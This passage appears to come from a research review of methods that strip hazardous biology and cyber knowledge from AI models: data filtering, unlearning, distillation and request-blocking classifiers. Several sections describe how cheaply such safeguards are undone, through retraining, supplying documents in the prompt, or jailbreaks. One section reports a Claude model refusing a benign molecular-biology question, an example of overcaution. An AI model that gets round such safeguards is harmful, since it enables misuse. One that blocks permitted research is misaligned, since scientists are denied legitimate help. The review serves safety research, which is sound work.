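- Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 sets of mutations in human viruses. The average correlation with laboratory results was 0.034, far below that of an unfiltered ESM-2 model.
- Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, asked which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. Evo 2 did no better than chance, while EVEscape, a tool built for the purpose, scored 0.8 on a scale where chance is 0.5.
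- On 110 genomes of harmful human viruses, Black and colleagues measured a median perplexity of 3.84. Guessing evenly among four nucleotides would give 4.
- When users prompted Evo 2 for human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

The perplexity figure may be slightly too high, because Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once. A more serious problem is that these tests had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the scores show that the released model is weak on viruses but not how much of that weakness filtering caused.

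The same problem affects the evidence on what Evo 2 kept. Arc Institute reports over 90% accuracy in distinguishing harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a human gene linked to breast cancer. That rules out a collapse in performance on human genetics, but an unfiltered version might have scored higher. *GENERator* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that a genome model can perform well without training on viral genomes. It describes a model trained only on eukaryotic DNA, for reasons unrelated to safety, that performs strongly in that domain.

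### Vaccines, gene therapy and phage research

Virologists use these models for public health. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to look for dangerous Covid-19 variants, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. The paper also cites another research group that used an earlier ESM model to improve antibodies against the virus.

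Black and colleagues warn that limiting what genome models can do with viruses may also hold back vaccine design, especially in an epidemic, but they did not measure this harm. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an engineering biology consortium, calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk, because these tools could matter greatly to vaccine development and agriculture. After surveying researchers, Rosetta Commons (2025) wrote that it did not expect the protein-design community to agree on which safeguard is most effective. The options included limits on training data.

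In gene therapy, the risk depends on which virus the treatment uses. Many therapies deliver genes with lentiviral vectors, which are disabled viruses derived from HIV. The proteins of these vectors belong to the retrovirus family, whose scores fell most in the ESM-2 study, so a tier-1 or tier-3 filter would probably make a model much less useful for improving them. The study did not test vector design, so this is an inference from its scores on retroviral proteins in general.

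Phage researchers should lose less than other virologists. Evo 2 kept phage genomes, and even the tier-1 filter, which removed phages, hardly changed mutation predictions for the one phage family with five datasets. ESM3-open excluded viral sequences more broadly. For phages, the loss seems to outweigh the safety benefit, because they do not infect people and some doctors use them against resistant bacteria.

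Virologists can limit the practical effect of filtering on their work by using other tools or by training a filtered model on the missing viruses themselves. *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* found that models built from alignments of related sequences did about as well as protein language models on 47 sets of viral mutations. Training a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on the missing viruses cost Maiwald and colleagues less than $80 in computing. This retraining still requires suitable data and someone who knows how to train the model, and the option to do it makes the safeguard easier to undo.

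### Why text is harder to separate

A general language model would probably lose more capability for the same protection, partly because text has no taxonomic labels and developers have to rely on fallible classifiers, as Chen and colleagues did. A single medical review may also cover several subjects, so removing it removes information about each of them, whereas a protein record belongs to one named organism.

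Subjects in text also depend on one another more than virus families seem to. Removing some virus families hardly affected predictions for the others, but Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model got worse at medicine and chemistry when only biology articles were removed. Users may also ask a language model to reason across subjects, which none of the three protein tasks requires. For example, a user might ask why a vaccine works poorly in older people, and a gap in virology could make the answer wrong or incomplete even if the model's knowledge of ageing and immunology were intact.

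The largest difference is that the researchers in the protein study put every virus in the forget domain and compared it with the rest of life, from bacteria to mammals. A language model that lost all of virology but kept botany and zoology would also look good on that comparison. Developers of general models usually want to remove only a small, dangerous part of virology. Taxonomic labels cannot separate that part from the rest, because the same viral protein can be useful to someone designing a vaccine and to someone designing a weapon.

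## Tests of whether removed knowledge stays removed

A method that removes very little knowledge will also do very little damage, so the capability losses from two methods are comparable only if both removed the same amount. WMDP scores can't establish that, because a model may still contain knowledge that it has stopped showing. Researchers therefore use a relearning test, in which they train the altered model further on the removed subject and measure how much training it needs to match an unaltered model. Knowledge that returns almost at once was probably still in the weights. In the published comparisons, filtered models took longer to recover than unlearned ones, but at the sizes tested, restoring even a filtered model cost less than $100 in computing.

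### Hidden and removed knowledge

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how much they know. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, the equivalent of perfectly filtering out Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which copied the same outputs but started from random weights, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

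Relearning can reverse a ranking of methods by how well they remove knowledge while preserving other abilities. Before any relearning, the unlearning methods GradDiff and MaxEnt offered a good balance between keeping English and losing Korean. Further training on Korean undid much of the apparent removal, and a method that takes far more computation then performed better.

A badly damaged model also relearns slowly, which can be mistaken for successful removal. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* includes a test of DEMix, an older modular design with no shared core, on children's stories. Further training raised its compute ratio on the removed topics only from 0.26 to 0.30, the lowest result of any method. But its ratio on general stories was just 0.25, so it had hardly learned to predict stories.

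Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model was somewhat worse than their filtered models on general subjects, so they checked whether this weakness could explain its resistance to relearning. They compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the SGTM model's general loss. In the later stages of relearning, the SGTM model and the equally weak model with the lighter filter behaved alike. SGTM's small final lead over that filter is therefore probably due to general weakness rather than deeper removal.

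### Results side by side

| Source | Parameters | Method | Result of further training on the removed subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | SGTM | Matched an ordinary model after 92 million biology tokens |
| | | Strict filter | 92 million |
| | | Weak filter | 85 million |
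| | | RMU | 13 million |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token removal | Needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| | | Loss masking | 3 times as many |
| | | Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* | 26 million | GRAM | Compute ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.86 |
| | | Filtering | 0.78 to 0.87 |
| | | MaxEnt | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Protein filtering | Matched an unfiltered model for $47 to $79 |

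Comparisons within a study are the most reliable, and they show that unlearning is less durable than filtering. In the children's stories experiment, further training on a small sample closed about 89% of the gap between the MaxEnt model and the ordinary model, against roughly 40% for GRAM and filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so its removal looked the most thorough by the usual measure, loss on the forget domain. Yet it caught up with the unfiltered model sooner than the filtered models did.

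The studies disagree on how much better document filtering resists relearning than RMU does. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model needed 6.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model to relearn the removed knowledge, but Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford's filter left in the many passing mentions of medicine on otherwise unrelated web pages, so their model had less to relearn. Shilov and colleagues filtered Wikipedia, whose articles are easier to sort by subject. The amount of knowledge that filtering removes therefore varies, and a developer can't assume that a filter that barely reduces general ability will also keep the knowledge from being relearned easily.

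### Tokens, steps and dollars

The rows of the table are hard to compare because the studies stopped training at different points. Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford trained until the altered model matched the unaltered one. The GRAM researchers trained on a fixed amount of text and recorded how far each model had recovered. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as resistant throughout a test of 305 million tokens, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same figure as the amount needed to undo the filter.

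Steps are an even worse unit, because one step can process any amount of text. The 10,000 steps in the Deep Ignorance test averaged about 30,000 tokens each. In Shilov and colleagues' test, each step included 260,000 biology tokens, so the SGTM model recovered in 350 steps. The Deep Ignorance test had 29 times as many steps but only about three times as many tokens on the removed subject.

The same number of tokens is also a larger share of some models' training data than of others'. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia collection, or about 137 million. The weakly filtered model therefore needed about 62% as much biology text as ordinary training would have given it, and the RMU model needed less than 10%. By this measure, filtering removed most of the subject. The Deep Ignorance test used more tokens, 305 million, but this is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion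 the model was pretrained on.

Converting tokens to computation makes the costs easier to compare. Training takes roughly

$$C = 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

arithmetic operations. For Deep Ignorance this gives $6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3.05 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$, or 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations). Maiwald and colleagues needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs for their largest protein model, which they price at 47 to 79 dollars. They estimate that a single run against Deep Ignorance would cost about 50 dollars. Shilov and colleagues' SGTM run comes to about 0.3 exaFLOPs, or roughly one dollar at the same rate, once the ordinary text mixed in with the biology is counted.

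Training on a large number of tokens can be this cheap because pretraining uses so many more. A safeguard that lasts ten times longer than others can therefore still cost very little to undo. These prices exclude the work of finding suitable data. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be for other kinds of data.

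### Model size and durability

It is unclear whether removal becomes more durable in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, and that this share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. But Maiwald and colleagues found that in protein models, the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so any fixed amount of relearning was a smaller share of their pretraining.

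The GRAM researchers report that larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge, but their test got relatively weaker as the models grew. They used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, which was about 22% of the text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. They acknowledge that the fixed sample helps explain the trend, and they expect even filtered models to recover partially if someone uses much more text.

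Larger models cost more money to restore. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs of computation for the protein model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs for the one with 3 billion. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, which could account for the whole increase. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

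### Further training on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, which can unintentionally remove a fragile safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise, while the models protected by circuit breaking quickly recovered much of the knowledge they had seemed to lose. This durability may be the most practical advantage of filtering for ordinary customers.

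Training on harmless data can restore some of the ability a model lost to filtering if the data teaches the same kind of task. Maiwald and colleagues trained their most heavily filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The correlation between its predictions and measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 on release to 0.214, which made up 63% of its original shortfall against the unfiltered model. On a separate group of 16 viral datasets, the training made up 33% of the shortfall. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

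### Restoring a subject for people who need it

Developers can also use relearning to restore removed knowledge for approved users, and this worked almost completely for the protein models. After Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral knowledge, they gave the restored and unfiltered models the same further training on mutation data. The two models' correlations then differed by no more than 0.001 on viral proteins and 0.005 on other proteins. Shilov and colleagues are less optimistic about language models, citing evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

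The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, restoration raised loss on these proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, increasing perplexity by about 1% to 3%. Filtering itself had changed perplexity by less than 1%, so restoration harmed performance on these proteins more than filtering did.

Supplying documents avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in its prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. This "open-book" result shows that filtering removes stored facts but leaves the ability to use facts in the prompt. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test is weak evidence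 about harder work, such as combining several papers into a plan.

The result weakens filtering as a safeguard, particularly for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look up the information without the model. This argument is more persuasive for single facts than for tasks where the model must interpret what it finds. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness as filtering.

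The same ability means that legitimate users lose less when knowledge is removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect the model to a library that only trusted users can access. A virologist would then get back much of the missing factual knowledge without a separate model. This works only while the provider controls access to the model. The virologist's question must also match something in the library, whereas a model that had learned the subject could use that knowledge unprompted.

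Circuit breaking can stop a filtered model from using hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added it to their filtered models, the models did badly on the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But a vetted virologist using such a model would presumably get similarly poor answers about a paper they had uploaded. The combined defence still failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts.

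### Distillation after unlearning

A developer who has already trained a model can make unlearning more durable through distillation, which takes more computation. A new model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has been through unlearning, the student copies its behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in the teacher's weights. Lee and colleagues found that such students relearned the removed subject much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

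Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining, so they also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to erase. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

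UNDO saves compute only for developers who would otherwise pretrain a second time. For a developer who has not yet trained the model, filtering requires far less extra compute, since it added less than 1% in Deep Ignorance. UNDO makes more sense for companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones, because they can apply unlearning before distillation with little extra compute.

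The student also inherits the teacher's lost accuracy on other skills. In the arithmetic experiment, removing multiplication and division with MaxEnt lowered the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. Lee and colleagues then trained students until they reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance, so training could stop when a student's accuracy was about 76%.

On hazardous knowledge the cost was higher. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning the WMDP subjects. Relearning became slower in every case, but MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 4.88%, apparently in percentage points. Erasing more of the teacher did far more damage:

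| Share erased ($\alpha$) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the model kept 80% of its above-chance accuracy, and at 0.6 it kept none. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute this to too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original 2 trillion. In their small experiments, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 needed 20% to 35% of the pretraining text, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. With the limited repair training they used, UNDO's balance between durability and MMLU was no better than that of methods that require less compute.

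They did not report virology or computer security separately. If the teacher model has lost knowledge of ordinary virology, as two of the three models did after RMU in 2024, the student model will probably lack it too. Distillation would then make that accidental loss as hard to reverse as the intended loss.

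## What developers of released models report

Developers of released models publish much less about removal than research groups do. Some say that they filtered hazardous material, but they rarely compare the result with an unfiltered version. The Chinese company Moonshot AI is an exception. It measured how much its data removal reduced a model's hacking ability, but did not publish matching figures for ordinary programming. An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has argued that filtering strong enough to matter would weaken models too much in science. Anthropic relies mainly on blocking risky requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model and has drawbacks of its own.

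### Filtering without published comparisons

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it said it had filtered some harmful CBRN material out of their pretraining data. It gave no scores for unfiltered versions, so outsiders can't tell how much hazardous knowledge the filter removed, or whether it made the models worse at ordinary biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's training and safety tests, lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods used to clean the training data. The card's description of the data does not specify what the classifiers looked for, which could have been spam, hazardous material or both.

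According to a secondhand account, Anthropic filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) data in the hope of keeping Claude Opus 4 below its ASL-3 threshold. The account comes from a participant in an online discussion, who cited no document. Anthropic requires stronger protections above that threshold because the model might substantially help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not show that the filtered model was below the threshold, and it released Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. If the account is right, the filter removed too little to make the other protections unnecessary. The account includes no information on how much the filter reduced the model's ability in ordinary biology or chemistry.

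The same participant wrote that Anthropic had considered filtering for later, more capable models but decided that filtering would have to remove too much of both sciences. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a fuller version of this argument on the social network X in early 2026.

### Wei's case against filtering

Wei acknowledged what makes filtering attractive. If a model knows little about a dangerous subject, it can't help with it even after someone has got round its safeguards or stolen its weights. Anthropic had nevertheless looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Some of Wei's reasons are findings and others are expectations:

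| Claim | Type |
|---|---|
| Removing only material directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on capability in those fields | Finding |
| Broader filtering had mixed results | Finding |
| Anthropic also tried to filter data relevant to models doing their own research with tools, but this gave too little assurance against misuse | Finding, loosely worded |
| Filtering will become less effective as models rely more on tools and less on learned knowledge | Expectation |
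| Effective filtering would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making models much less useful for science | Expectation |
| The lower risk might not be worth the lost benefits to the life sciences | Value judgement |

The claim about lost science, which matters most for capability costs, is therefore a forecast. Wei wrote that Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but that this would likely have meant removing that much knowledge. The post gives no figures for the findings either, and doesn't mention model sizes, the tests used or the share of data removed.

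Very little may have changed since August 2025, when Anthropic published its encouraging filtering experiment. In that experiment, the score was only very slightly above chance before filtering, which removed a third of that margin. The result could fairly be described as either a large relative reduction or a small effect.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, who led the Deep Ignorance study, replied in a personal capacity. O'Brien welcomed the post and agreed that naive filtering would struggle to be precise, but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about the method. The reply asked:

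- how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for a given loss of dangerous capability;
- whether the filter was a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages;
- whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless text on related subjects, or fine-tuned the models on such text afterwards;
- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts;
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

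The answers could change the interpretation of Wei's forecast. For example, the Deep Ignorance blocklist seems to have discarded mostly harmless documents. If Anthropic had used a similar blocklist, the expected damage to science would be partly due to a bad filter. But Anthropic's published experiment used a trained classifier, so its internal work probably did not depend on a blocklist alone.

O'Brien also pointed to Deep Ignorance, where filtering brought hazard scores close to chance without a notable loss in college biology. This is weak evidence against Wei's view because the tests were limited and the models knew little biology to begin with. Wei was considering models that can help with laboratory work, and making such a model useless to a weapon-maker is much harder than making a small model fail a test. A strong model may also infer some of what the filter removed, as several people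 in the discussion suggested.

The published experiments only slightly support Wei's forecast. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model, broader filtering did much more damage to neighbouring subjects, but the model was very small. Rathi and Radford removed medicine with little apparent damage to biology, but their "medicine" category included virology and immunology, the subjects scientists would lose if Wei is right.

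A direct test of filtering at moderate size would not be expensive for a large developer. One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. A test at that size would not show how filtering affects the largest models. O'Brien wrote that two groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power, and hoped that Anthropic would publish anything it had already done.

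### Tools and open weights

Wei's point about tools would apply even to a filter that removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else. A model with web access could still look the knowledge up, so its developer would need a way to stop the model from using it, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous requests. One participant concluded that a developer with a good enough monitor would not need the filter.

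O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test supports the first part of this argument. The conclusion holds only if the monitor almost never fails and the developer controls it, which rules out models that people can download. If the monitor sometimes fails, the model's ignorance is a useful second barrier, because an attacker still has to find the missing material and give it to the model.

In the reply, O'Brien distinguished between closed and open-weight models. Developers of closed models such as Claude can reasonably debate whether filtering is worth its drawbacks, because they have other safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals and run it without a monitor, so its developer has few alternatives to removing the hazardous knowledge.

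By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become less confident about filtering open-weight models too, and worried that Deep Ignorance had been too optimistic. In 2025, O'Brien had thought it mattered little that an attacker could retrain a filtered model or give it the missing documents. Working with AI agents that run experiments around the clock changed that view. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient by itself and wants open-weight developers to invest in safeguards that survive retraining.

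This brings O'Brien closer to Wei on tools, although Wei's preferred solution, classifiers that screen requests and answers, is unavailable for open-weight models. Wei also limited the argument to chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with little legitimate use.

### A general model and a scientists' model

In reply, O'Brien proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would serve more than 99% of users and might know biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other version further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

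This looks feasible because Maiwald and colleagues' protein models recovered almost completely, but language models may not recover as well. The developer would also have to fine-tune and test two models, though a modular method such as GRAM might avoid some of that work.

The proposal assumes, as O'Brien suggested, that a fairly small group of scientists needs the knowledge close to the dangerous material, while most of the risk comes from the general public. But some legitimate users, such as a second-year doctoral student, need more than first-year knowledge and may belong to an institution that never registers. The scientists' version would also contain everything the filter had removed, so anyone who stole its weights would get all of it. The advantage that Wei conceded to filtering would apply only to the general version.

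### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from its training data and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. It kept general programming in both.

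*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot expanded its later training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both, then compared the resulting model with one trained with both included.

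The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds scores for two other models on the same test:

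| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing hazardous knowledge from K3.1 Pro doubled its failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still gained 47.7 points over its predecessor. It would have gained 57.2 without the removal, which therefore prevented about 17% of the improvement.

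One reason may be that it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the new model would have kept any security knowledge that K3 learned in pretraining. Rathi and Radford likewise found filtering much less effective when it started partway through pretraining. Another reason may be that writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

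The published scores also can't show whether the removal harmed ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for K3. The model clearly still programs well after the removal, but the extra training could easily have hidden a loss of two or three points, and any damage to debugging or low-level code might not appear in these averages. Moonshot already had the version it needed for a fair comparison and would only have had to run the coding tests on it.

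Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, not to make the model ignorant of hacking. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A small reduction in capability may be enough for that aim, but it offers much less protection to someone running vulnerable software. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak". The weights can now be downloaded from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

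### Hacking ability in Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote in the announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability. Anthropic did not describe the method, which could have been data filtering, unlearning or a change in the training tasks.

The same announcement reports a notable improvement in software engineering over Opus 4.6, especially on the hardest problems. gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7* (2026) gives scores of 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, and 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Of the 11 benchmarks in Anthropic's launch chart, only two fell:

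| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known software vulnerabilities) | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 83.7% | 79.3% |

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, likewise describes the two models as similar in cybersecurity, with Opus 4.7 ahead in general capability. A successful targeted reduction would improve programming while hacking stayed level, as happened here. But Anthropic has not published scores for a version trained without the reduction, so nobody outside the company can tell how much hacking would have improved in that version, or whether programming would have improved more. Nothing connects the drop in web search to the cyber work, though the published scores can't rule out a connection.

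Anthropic left out training aimed at cyber tasks when developing Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. This withholds practice rather than removing knowledge, so it is not strictly filtering or unlearning. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had done the same with Opus 4.8, and that Opus 5 still became better at cybersecurity as its general ability grew.

The omission may have affected some skills more than others. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. But it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. That difference would suit ordinary programmers, who need to find flaws in their own code much more often than to exploit them. The system card describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general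 evaluations, and ahead on some.

But Mythos 5 is a poor control, because the two models differ in more than their cyber training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that size explains part of the gap and expects that leaving out cyber training will not work for long. Even if the omission reduced exploit writing, Opus 5 could still carry out some attacks. The UK AI Security Institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access.

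### Blocking requests instead of removing knowledge

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security organisations. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation).

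At launch, these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. It also reports that, in its tests, Fable scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers did not trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they did. A historian or accountant therefore loses no capability, while even the best removal methods seem to reduce capability slightly for such users.

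Some users lose much more than the average. Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Suppose 3% of all sessions concern those subjects and the classifiers trigger in 80% of them. That would add only 2.4 percentage points to the overall rate, but biologists and chemists would lose the stronger model most of the time. Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release Fable sooner.

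Anthropic's own tests suggest that the loss to those scientists is substantial. In blinded comparisons, its researchers preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos models to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The Opus answers may still have been useful, and are better than a refusal.

Harmful and harmless work overlap, which is a problem for blocking as well as filtering. Mythos models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. This skill could help develop gene therapies, which use these viruses to carry genes into cells, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier that sees only the request may not be able to distinguish between the two purposes.

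Unlike a pretraining filter, a classifier is easy to change after release. For Opus 5, Anthropic allowed all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked searches in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. According to thezvi, the classifiers' trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% with Fable to 5% with Opus 5. The 42% rate shows that classifiers can trigger far more often on particular kinds of work than they do on average across all sessions.

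Newer safeguards can be stricter than older ones. The biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe one case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from clinical samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%.

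This is a single question with a single grader, so it can't show how often Claude blocks legitimate research. Constantinides also recalls earlier Claude models refusing to explain the structure of DNA in the same week that they freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses, but this too is an anecdote. The saponin case does show how a block can make Claude less useful to researchers without protecting anyone, since they got good answers elsewhere for a few cents.

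Approved users can avoid some of these blocks. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, and security professionals can apply for exemptions in their own field. Everyone else remains restricted, as with removable modules. Blocking also reduces privacy. For models of this class, Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, although it says it will not train on the data.

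In more than 1,000 hours of testing for rewards, outsiders found no universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguard classifiers across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. A successful jailbreak would give users access to knowledge that a well-filtered model would not have, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.
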